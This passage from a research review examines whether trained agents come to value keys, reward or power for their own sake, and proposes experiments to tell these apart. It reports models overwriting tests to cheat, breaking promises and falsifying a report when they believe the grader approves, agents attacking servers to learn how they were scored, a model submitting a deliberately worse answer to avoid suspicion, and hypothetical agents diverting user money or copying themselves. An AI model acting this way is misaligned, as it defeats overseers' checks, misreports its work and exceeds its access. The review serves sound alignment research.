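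The blue diamond had itself been a rewarded goal, so these agents don't show an instrumental subgoal becoming a terminal value. They also had little opportunity to unlearn seeking it. In the simplest two-stage training, no blue diamonds appeared in the second stage, so the agent couldn't learn that reaching one no longer brought a reward. In Brown and Young's model, an object loses value when it appears as an unrewarded distractor. By the same reasoning, an agent that learned to seek keys in one stage might keep doing so even after a long second stage without keys, because it never encountered a useless key there.

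### Withdrawing the reward while learning continues

In all these tests the weights were frozen, so extinction could not occur. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) simulated an agent that kept learning after the reward stopped. The agent moved around a grid of 25 squares with a few obstacles and had to find a green square. A simulated caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 each time it reached the square, and every step forward carried a penalty of 0.045. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left and this reward stopped.

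The agent's performance quickly dropped to zero. This looks like extinction in an animal, but it may have depended on the penalty for moving. A four-step route had earned 0.4 and incurred a penalty of 0.18. Without the caregiver, the route earned nothing and still incurred the penalty, so an agent that turned on the spot did better. If there had been no penalty, no behaviour would have earned more than any other, and the old habit might have lasted much longer during training.

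Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave the agent a second network, which learned to predict the caregiver's rewards. When the caregiver left, this network's predictions replaced the missing rewards, and the agent continued to reach the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. After training with one obstacle, the agent also learned from these internal rewards to do better in grids with five, where its results did not differ significantly from those of an agent that still received the caregiver's rewards.

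This is an example of an acquired reward. The agent first sought the square because the caregiver rewarded it for doing so, and later because its own reward function gave a positive reward for it. Rigoli suggests that something similar happens to a child who first respects tradition to win approval. But the agent's values changed because the researchers built in a network to change them and switched it on when the caregiver left. The simulation shows that such a mechanism can keep a behaviour going, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such a mechanism.

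The acquired reward also persisted partly because the second network, which learned from the caregiver's rewards, got no further examples after the caregiver left. If it had kept learning from episodes in which reaching the square brought no reward, it should have learned to predict none, and the behaviour should have disappeared.

The agent may acquire a different goal from the one the caregiver rewarded. When the researchers trained the second network on a twelfth of the usual data, the agent earned more and more internal reward but reached the square less often. It had learned to move in loops that the faulty network rewarded.

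In a further simulation, the agent could move a boulder that blocked another player's path, and the caregiver rewarded the agent when the other player reached its goal. An agent with the internal reward network kept helping after the caregiver left. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner warn that if the caregiver had instead rewarded the agent for moving the boulder, it would have learned that moving boulders was the goal. They did not run this version, but it would be easy to test by giving the trained agent a boulder that blocked nobody.

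### Making the reward worthless to a network

Some researchers have tested deep networks in a way much like devaluation, but without a subgoal. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced the test, and *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) simplified it. The agent's world has two end points. The first gives a reward of 4 and the second gives 2, so the agent learns to head for the first from almost everywhere. The researchers then reduce the first reward to 1. The agent learns about this change only in a small zone around the first end point, and it cannot leave that zone without ending the episode. The researchers then freeze its learning and test it from starting positions throughout its world.

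This resembles making a rat ill from its food in the home cage and then giving it a lever in another chamber. An agent that works out the consequences of its actions should head for the second end point, even from places it has not visited since the change. A model-free agent that has learned only from its own visits should keep heading for the first.

Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that use neural networks to learn a model of their world from images. Both adapted poorly. In the 2020 paper, MuZero, another model-based agent, did better than a model-free method but fell well short of ideal model-based behaviour.

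Experiments with much simpler agents suggest why. Wan and colleagues built three agents that stored their models in tables instead of neural networks. All three learned the original task equally well, but only one adapted to the change. That agent used its model to update the values of randomly chosen states, including states it had not visited recently. Another updated only the value of its current state, so its values outside the zone stayed out of date. An agent can therefore learn that a reward has lost its worth, have a model of how to reach it, and still pursue it because of outdated values.

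Deep reinforcement learning agents have an additional problem because they learn from stored past experiences. If they keep old experiences in which the first end point earned 4, these interfere with learning that it now earns 1. If they discard all their old experiences, they may forget the rest of their world. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes discarding only the old experiences from the area that has changed. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that the standard versions of PlaNet and Dreamer failed the test again, but that both passed with this modification and adapted faster with a different one.

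These experiments show that devaluing a reward for a deep network is practical. But they devalued the agent's final goal, and the tasks had no key or other means that the agent might have kept seeking. No published test that devalues a subgoal in a deep network has been found.

No known study has looked inside a network for a stored value of a useless subgoal. Such a search is feasible, since Mini and colleagues (2023), cited by Brown and Young, found circuits that guide a maze-solving network. A simple first step would be to apply Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun method to the keys. Researchers could show the critic the same maze with three unopened chests and vary the number of keys in the inventory. An accurate forecast of reward should stop rising after the third key. If the forecast kept rising, the critic would be storing a value for useless keys, although researchers would still need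 to find out whether the actor used that value.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A devaluation test for keys would need only a few additions to the maze game. Suppose red keys open red chests, blue keys open blue chests, and each colour has more chests than keys. Opening a chest earns a reward of 1, and taking a key earns nothing. The screen also shows a red lamp and a blue lamp, which are always lit in these mazes.

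Between mazes, the agent trains in small rooms that contain unlocked chests and no keys. In these rooms one of the lamps is sometimes out, and opening a chest of that lamp's colour then gives a reward of −1 instead of +1. The agent can learn that a chest is not worth opening when its lamp is out. It never sees an unlit lamp and a key together, so training never directly teaches it to leave a key alone.

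For the test, the researchers freeze the weights and put the agent in a maze with the red lamp out. Red keys still open red chests, but the chests are no longer worth opening. They count how many keys of each colour the agent takes before it opens its first chest. They use the blue lamp for half the agents, in case one colour is easier to see.

Using a lamp avoids retraining the agent. Retraining can make a network forget other things, as it may have done in the tests of PlaNet and Dreamer. It can also change both what the network pursues and what it predicts, so nobody could tell afterwards which of the two had caused the original behaviour.

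The researchers first have to check that the agent applies what it learned about the lamps to the mazes. They could start it next to a red chest with a red key in its inventory. If it opens the chest while the red lamp is off, the test cannot show why it takes red keys. Balleine's test had the same problem while the rats did not know that food was worth little on a full stomach.

Three control agents would help to interpret the results. The first trains in mazes where the lamps are sometimes out, which gives it a direct reason to skip the worthless keys. If it can't learn to skip them, the task is too hard for the network. The second earns 0.3 for every key, whatever the lamps show, and shows how an agent behaves when keys are rewarded for their own sake. The third trains in mazes where chests open without keys, and shows how often a network picks up keys for no reason connected with reward.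 This last control matters because a language-model agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) picked up a useless key in 17 per cent of its runs.

If the main agent takes blue keys and leaves red ones, it was seeking red keys as a means. If it takes both, the researchers need another test to tell whether it is acting out of habit. In separate rooms, they could teach the agent to push a boulder aside to reach an unlocked chest, then put some of the keys in the test mazes behind boulders. An agent with only a habit of walking towards keys should get stuck at the boulder, while an agent that assigns value to getting the key should combine the two skills, if its network can do so. The researchers can check that by seeing whether the first control agent pushes boulders aside for keys that are still useful.

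The remaining problem is to tell a stale value from an acquired reward. Researchers could train a probe to extract the network's forecast of reward from its activity, which is much harder to do with a rat. They could then compare the forecast just before and just after the agent takes a red key while the red lamp is off. The table gives the result that would support each explanation.

| Why the agent takes red keys | Red keys in the open, red lamp out | Red keys behind a boulder, red lamp out | Forecast of reward on taking a red key |
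|---|---|---|---|
| As a means to opening chests | Leaves them | Leaves them | Does not rise |
| Habit | Takes them | Does not push the boulder | May or may not rise |
| Stale cached value | Takes them | Pushes the boulder | Rises |
| Acquired reward | Takes them | Pushes the boulder | Does not rise |

The best evidence for a terminal value would be an agent that works to get a red key even though it correctly predicts that the key will bring no reward. As with the probes of language models, the researchers would also have to change the agent's prediction and see whether its choices change. If lowering the predicted reward makes the agent ignore red keys, it was pursuing them because of the reward it expected.

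*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) suggests another check, since it defines what an agent intends by how its behaviour adapts when someone intervenes on its environment. For example, a CoinRun agent trained with coins in varied places stops heading for the end of the level if a coin is directly in front of it, so the paper concludes that the agent intended to get the coin. Similarly, the researchers could unlock all the chests in a maze and leave the keys in place, with both lamps lit. An agent that takes keys only to open chests should go straight to the chests. This check can show that the keys were a means, but an agent that stopped for them might still be acting from habit.

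## Language-model agents and the argument that AI may seek power for its own sake

Unlike a maze agent, which starts training with no information about keys, a language model has already learned about keys, test scores, money and power from vast amounts of text before anyone rewards it for anything. If the model pursues one of these things where that thing is useless, reinforcement may not be the reason.

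### Useless keys on a text map

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, in small mazes drawn with text symbols. The model is given the whole map and told to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, choosing one step at a time. In every run where a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal.

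The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. About 97 per cent of its moves lay on a shortest route to the goal, but 75 per cent of the rest went towards the key. Other mazes had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model took the key in 67.3 per cent of these runs, whereas an indifferent agent might have taken it about half the time. Because taking the key did not lengthen the route, even a slight attraction could have decided which way the model went.

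These results do not show that reinforcement taught the model to value keys, because the researchers did not train it in the mazes. They suspect that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

The prompt may have added to the attraction. In every run, it included the rule that keys unlock doors and an instruction to pick up the key before trying to open a door, and it showed at each step whether the model was carrying a key. These details could reasonably suggest that the key would matter. The researchers could test how much of the attraction came from the word "key" and the instructions by replacing the key with a pebble and leaving out any mention of its use.

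To find out whether reinforcement plays a part, researchers could train a language model in mazes where keys are useful, then compare it with a copy without that training in mazes where keys are useless. No known experiment has done this. The closest ones compare models before and after reinforcement learning, but they concern passing tests and getting high scores.

### Learning to pass the tests

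Developers often train language models to write programs by running tests on the code and rewarding the model if the tests pass. The developers care about the tests only as a sign that the program works. But the model earns reward for passing them, just as the agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* did for standing on the top rung of the ladder. A model can sometimes earn this reward by cheating, for example by overwriting the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking.

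In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B on coding tasks that allowed cheating. Before and after this training, they tested it on new tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so that it could pass only by cheating or by writing code to fit the faulty tests. On one set of these tasks, its pass rate rose from 3 per cent to 38 per cent.

Like the mazes with surplus keys, these tasks separate a means from its intended goal. A model that wanted a correct program would have little reason to satisfy a test it could see was wrong, though it might take the test as evidence of what the user really wanted. But passing tests had itself earned reward throughout training, so the experiment does not show a model pursuing something that had been only a step toward reward.

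Some of the models had first learned to follow written rules, including one against gaming evaluations. They learned to cheat on the coding tasks too, but this carried over only partly to a different set of tasks, on which they remained less likely to cheat than the original model. One of these tasks was to write a thank-you note when the prompt included the scoring rule, which was based on how often words like "grateful" appeared.

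In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two larger models, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, on many kinds of coding task that allowed cheating. The models found some of the tricks themselves. GPT-OSS-120B learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success, and it often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning.

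Yudelson and Ivanov believe that the models learned a set of tricks and a slight drive to use them, rather than a general drive for reward. A general drive should have made them cheat more wherever they could game the reward, but they cheated more mainly in tasks that resembled their training. In one unfamiliar task, they could have searched the files for the program that calculated the reward and exploited a flaw in it. They usually didn't look, though they exploited the flaw the few times they did.

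On this reading, the models have something closer to habits than a new value. But failing to search is weak evidence that an agent doesn't want what it would find. The models may not have expected to find anything, and Yudelson and Ivanov note that the models' training included a slight penalty for long answers, which could have discouraged searching.

### Changing what the grader rewards

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that can distinguish a fixed habit from a goal. The test resembles devaluation, except that it changes what the model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. A model that breaks rules because it expects the grader to approve should stop when it learns that the grader disapproves.

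The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed a model acting on it. The researchers did not state the grader's preference in the prompt, because the model might then have recognised a test and done what it thought the testers wanted.

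Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and was given a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. The researchers did this with two checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 model, one from early and one from late in a reinforcement learning run that trained capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
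|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model usually kept its promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty, so a fixed habit of breaking promises can't explain its behaviour. It seems to have treated both keeping and breaking promises as ways to get the grader's approval. In a second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, the researchers again found a small difference early in the run and a large one late.

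This fits Christiano's expectation that training will tend to produce agents that pursue reward. Turner has accepted that language models might well become such agents.

The training may also have changed what the model believed about its situation. A researcher reported in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that awareness of being evaluated rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent between early and late checkpoints of this run. A model that more often thinks a grader is watching will follow the grader's wishes more often, even if it cares no more about grades than before. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, such as better recall of the documents, and found none adequate. They note that all their evidence about change during training comes from a single run.

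They also tested versions of GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 that the safety organisation Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks where the models learned to cheat. The documents now said that the grader and another party, such as users, preferred different ways of writing a loop in Python. Changing the grader's preference shifted GPT-OSS-120B's choices by an average of 33 percentage points before the cheating training and 86 afterwards. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

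The documents did not mention the tricks the models had learned, so Højmark and colleagues infer that the models had acquired a broad tendency to satisfy the grader. This seems to contradict Yudelson and Ivanov, but the two tests require different amounts of effort. Writing a loop in the grader's preferred style takes no extra effort, whereas gaming an unfamiliar task takes searching and ingenuity. A model with only a weak tendency to seek approval might do the first but not the second.

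### Is approval an end or a means?

An agent may want a grader's approval for its own sake, or because approval protects something else it wants. For instance, it might expect its developers to retrain it if it scores low. Højmark and colleagues say their measure cannot distinguish these motives, because in both cases the agent does whatever it believes the grader rewards.

Models' written reasoning has not settled the matter either. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that, during some capabilities training, o3 and newer models came to reason more about how their tasks were graded or overseen. A critical essay, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, quotes the researchers' warning that such reasoning "may be hard to classify definitively as terminal rather than instrumental".

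*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a prompt that asked for an odd or an even number but included a line of data suggesting that the opposite kind would earn a reward. A late checkpoint from a capabilities training run followed this hint more often than an early one. It did not do so when the line was labelled a cost or a loss, so it wasn't just obeying whatever stood out in the prompt. By the end of the run, it sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that people would review its reasoning if it did, in some cases reasoning that the threat was a bluff.

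One commenter argued that an agent with a secret long-term aim would be foolish to expose itself for such a trivial reward, and that the model therefore probably wanted reward on the task in front of it. The researcher who ran the test replied that the model had not yet been punished in training for seeming misaligned. The researcher added that it might also have judged, perhaps correctly, that getting caught would not lead anyone to retrain it heavily enough to remove its other aims. The researcher concluded that nobody could tell which kind of motive the model had.

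High scores in tests like these have no consequences if the developers do not use them for training, but the model has no way of knowing this. It may follow the grader because it mistakenly believes it is still in training, just as the maze agent may have taken surplus keys because it mistakenly expected more chests. To show that approval had become a terminal value, researchers would need a model that believed its score had no consequences and still tried to raise it.

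Incidents outside experiments also suggest that agents seek access and information in order to score well:

- OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August 2026 that they seemed mainly to want to learn how their evaluation was scored.
- An Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers submitted a deliberately worse solution because, as Højmark and colleagues recount, it thought that a perfect score would look suspicious.

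In both cases, access seems to have been a means to a score. Turner worries that agents may come to want such things even when they serve no further purpose.

### Turner's argument about power

Turner has argued that AI agents may come to seek power for its own sake. Power here includes money, computing resources and access to other systems. The argument has six premises:

1. People will set up AI systems to carry out tasks autonomously and reliably.
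2. Doing this will reinforce whatever behaviour gets tasks done, and that behaviour will generalise.
3. Many tasks involve gaining power.
4. The AI will complete those tasks by gaining power.
5. Training will therefore reinforce power-seeking actions again and again.
6. The computations that this strengthens will probably favour power for the AI itself, as well as for the user.

Turner concludes that the AI will probably seek power for itself when it can. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* describes a similar possibility, in which an AI adopts goals such as knowledge, power and resources because they were correlated with reward during training.

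The first five premises concern what the agent does, and the sixth concerns what it values. When two motives lead to the same action, reward can strengthen either one, as with the maze agent's keys. For example, an agent might acquire a server because it wants to finish the user's task or because it simply wants servers. This shows that training could produce an agent that values power, but not that it probably will.

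The sixth premise also involves a change in who benefits, from the user to the agent. An agent could value having more money in the user's account without wanting an account of its own. In Turner's example of a weak drive for power, the agent reserves slightly more computing time than it needs "just in case" and diverts a little of the user's money into its own wallet. Reserving too much computing time could easily grow out of rewarded behaviour. Diverting money is less likely to, because the user would probably penalise it if anyone noticed.

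Turner compares the argument to one about flattery. Chatbots may agree with users too readily because people approved of agreement during training, which strengthened a tendency to echo the user's beliefs. The analogy supports the idea that training can produce a general tendency nobody intended. But if this account is right, people rewarded flattery directly because they liked the answers, whereas few would knowingly reward an agent for taking their money.

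An agent with a stronger drive might copy itself onto another computer and explain that a backup would help it serve the user better. Turner likens this to motivated reasoning in people, and suggests that the agent might even believe it is loyal. Khursheed and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can produce such reasoning. They rewarded models for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as maths problems. Models that had previously learned rules against causing harm often argued that the rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". They argued this way before 92 per cent of their harmful answers, compared with 34 per cent for the original model after the same training.

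An agent's explanation of why it needs a backup may therefore be unreliable evidence of its motive. But these models were rewarded for harmful answers, not for gaining power, so they illustrate only one part of Turner's account.

### How the two predictions have fared

Turner made two predictions about AI agents and admitted that both were vague. The first was that agents would be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals. The second was that they would seek power in situations unlike their training, but in ways that did not seem part of a larger plan.

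*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) bears on the prediction about steering. It uses InstrumentalEval, a benchmark for behaviour such as a model avoiding shutdown or copying itself. Qwen3-30B Instruct displayed such behaviour in 81.69 per cent of cases when a sentence or two at the end of the prompt encouraged it, and in 2.82 per cent when the added text discouraged it.

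The model was therefore equally easy to steer towards power and away from it. Turner's prediction was about how easy it is to steer a model towards power compared with other goals. To test it, researchers would have to use equally short prompts to steer the same model towards goals such as tidiness or speed, and see whether power was easier.

The prediction about unfamiliar situations has weak support. *SysAdmin* (2026) gave current models system administration tasks and found power-seeking in an average of 1.82 per cent of them and resource acquisition in 0.87 per cent. The researchers readily detected the behaviour when they explicitly directed models towards such goals, so the low figures don't seem to come from an insensitive test. The benchmark shows that agents sometimes seek power without being told to, but not that reinforcement learning caused this or that the agents wanted power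 for its own sake.

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed an open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training by giving 16 of its checkpoints the 76 tasks in InstrumentalEval. Another language model judged whether each answer expressed power-seeking reasoning. The table shows some of the results.

| Stage of training | Answers judged to express power-seeking reasoning |
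|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The rate rose early but ended at less than half of where it started, whereas it should have kept rising if reinforcement learning always strengthened a desire for power. In a larger version of the model, the rate also ended lower than it started, at 22.4 per cent compared with 35.5. Most of the early rise came before reinforcement learning began. The peak is uncertain because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of the answers at step 200.

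The study is a poor test of Turner's argument, however, because his third premise probably did not hold in this training. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks mostly uses problems in areas such as mathematics and coding, and a model does not need money or extra computers to solve an equation. The argument predicts a growing desire for power only if gaining power helped the agent earn reward. A fair test would follow an agent through long training on tasks where gaining power helps it earn reward, such as running a simulated business.

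Alparslan and colleagues cut off answers at 1,024 tokens, which may also have affected the results. If the model's reasoning grew longer during training, more of its later answers may have ended before it said what it would do.

### Prudence or a desire for power?

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied that the intrinsic desire for power Turner described looked the same as the familiar instrumental one. A capable agent that handles many kinds of tasks in an unpredictable world should keep some savings and buy a little extra computing time, even if it can't say what it will use them for, just as people buy insurance. An agent that never did this would fail whenever a machine broke down or a price rose, and nobody would want to use it. Gwern thought that both of Turner's predictions had already come true, but that the instrumental view explained them equally well.

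Gwern also questioned whether it matters that some part of the agent seeks power without a further reason. Every agent has to stop deliberating at some point and act. A muscle contracts automatically when it receives a signal, yet the movement still serves the person's purpose. Similarly, an agent could carry out a sensible instrumental policy through a component that always gathers resources.

According to another commenter's paraphrase, Turner meant that the network's small components together make up an agent that desires power, not that the components have desires of their own. He also meant that they gather resources without a broader plan calling for it. Gwern did not understand this answer, and the exchange ended there.

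A third participant suggested that an agent might seek too much power simply because doing so had worked so often. This explanation lies between the two positions, since the tendency could be a habit or an outdated estimate of what power is worth. The agent would be making a mistake by its own standards, and it could learn to stop.

Turner and Gwern expect the same behaviour as long as extra resources might be useful, but they differ about an agent that knows the resources are useless. Suppose an agent knows that it has one last task, that its main server cannot fail, and that any spare server will be deleted when the task ends. It should refuse to pay for a spare if it wants servers only as a precaution, but should be willing to pay something if it wants them for their own sake.

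The agent may not believe it when told that the main server cannot fail. Suppose it would lose 50 points if the server failed, and it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of that happening. It should give up to 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 points for a spare. An agent that has no such doubt but values having another server for its own sake at 0.5 points will give up the same amount. The researchers can distinguish between the two agents by changing how many points a failure would lose them.

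| Why the agent would buy the spare server | Most it would pay if a failure costs 5 points | If a failure costs 50 | If a failure costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It thinks there is a 1% chance of failure | 0.05 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| It values having a server at 0.5 points | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An agent with both motives would give up the sum of the two amounts, so the best measure of how much it values servers in themselves is the amount it gives up for them when a failure would do almost no harm.

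To rule out a habit of ordering servers, the researchers should offer the spare through a tool the agent has never used. They would also need to test a copy from before reinforcement learning, in case the model had learned from text that backups are always a good idea. An outdated estimate of what servers are worth could still produce the second row of the table. To rule that out, they would have to let the agent keep learning while spare servers repeatedly proved useless, and see whether it stopped being willing to pay for them. They could also let the agent choose whether the user or the agent itself would own the server, since Turner's sixth premise concerns power for the AI.

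### Can an agent forget why it wanted something?

Redwood Research's 2026 essay *Fitness-Seekers* suggests another way a means could become an end. Suppose an AI has a secret long-term goal, and earns reward in training only so that its developers will deploy it and it can pursue the goal later. It reasons that it should seek reward only while this serves the goal. During training, seeking reward always serves the goal, so this condition never changes what the AI does. The essay argues that such unused reasoning might atrophy. The AI would then keep seeking reward or deployment after it had "forgotten" why it began.

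The same could happen to an agent that at first takes keys only to open chests. If it never encounters a surplus key in training, it could lose the part of its reasoning that would make it leave one alone.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a similar process. A model that first sought reward as a means to power might come to rely on a rule of thumb such as "go for the reward", because it would seldom need to think about power to do well in training.

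The main difficulty for this argument is that disuse alone does not weaken anything in a neural network. A policy-gradient update changes a weight only if changing it would alter the probability of the actions the agent took. If the condition has no effect on those probabilities, the update does not change it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* starts from the related point that very different motives can produce behaviour that reinforcement learning favours.

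Something else would have to remove the unused reasoning. Many training methods include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. But at a rate of one part in a million per step, the weights lose only about 1 per cent of their size in 10,000 steps. Other learning could overwrite the unused weights sooner, but a language model that lost the specific condition might easily work it out again using only its long-term goal and a general ability to reason about means and ends, which training keeps exercising.

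The long-term goal may also influence the AI's actions. If the AI decides to seek reward by reasoning from that goal, each reward strengthens both the reasoning and the goal. The goal would fall out of use only if the AI also developed a direct desire for reward and came to act on that desire instead.

The experimental evidence on whether unused preferences fade is mixed. Brown and Young's maze agents still preferred blue diamonds after 3 million training steps in which none appeared. Khursheed and colleagues, however, gave their models an artificial preference for American companies and found that rewarding the models for breaking other rules often weakened it, even though the rewards had nothing to do with America. But the preference and the rules came from the same document, so the models may have learned to disregard the whole document.

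Redwood Research acknowledges that the argument doesn't favour an AI that wants above all to be deployed over one with a secret long-term goal. The first kind might be prepared to give up reward for deployment, but it too would seldom need to do so in training, so that readiness should also atrophy. Redwood Research also doubts that a desire for reward would be stable if the AI reflected on what it wants. An AI that cares only about its current reward has little reason to preserve that desire for the future, whereas an AI with even a weak long-term goal has a reason to preserve that goal. The original long-term goal could therefore regain control after a period in which it had little effect, much as an extinguished response can return.

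Researchers could test for atrophy by giving a model a known long-term goal that it can serve by scoring well, then training it with reinforcement learning for a long time. At intervals, they would put copies of the model in a situation where a high score harms the goal. If the reason for scoring well fades, later copies should choose the score more often. They would also have to check that these copies still pursue the goal when no score is at stake, since otherwise the model may have lost the goal. If the copies still pursue it but no longer give up a high score to protect it, scoring well has become either a habit or something the model wants for its own sake.
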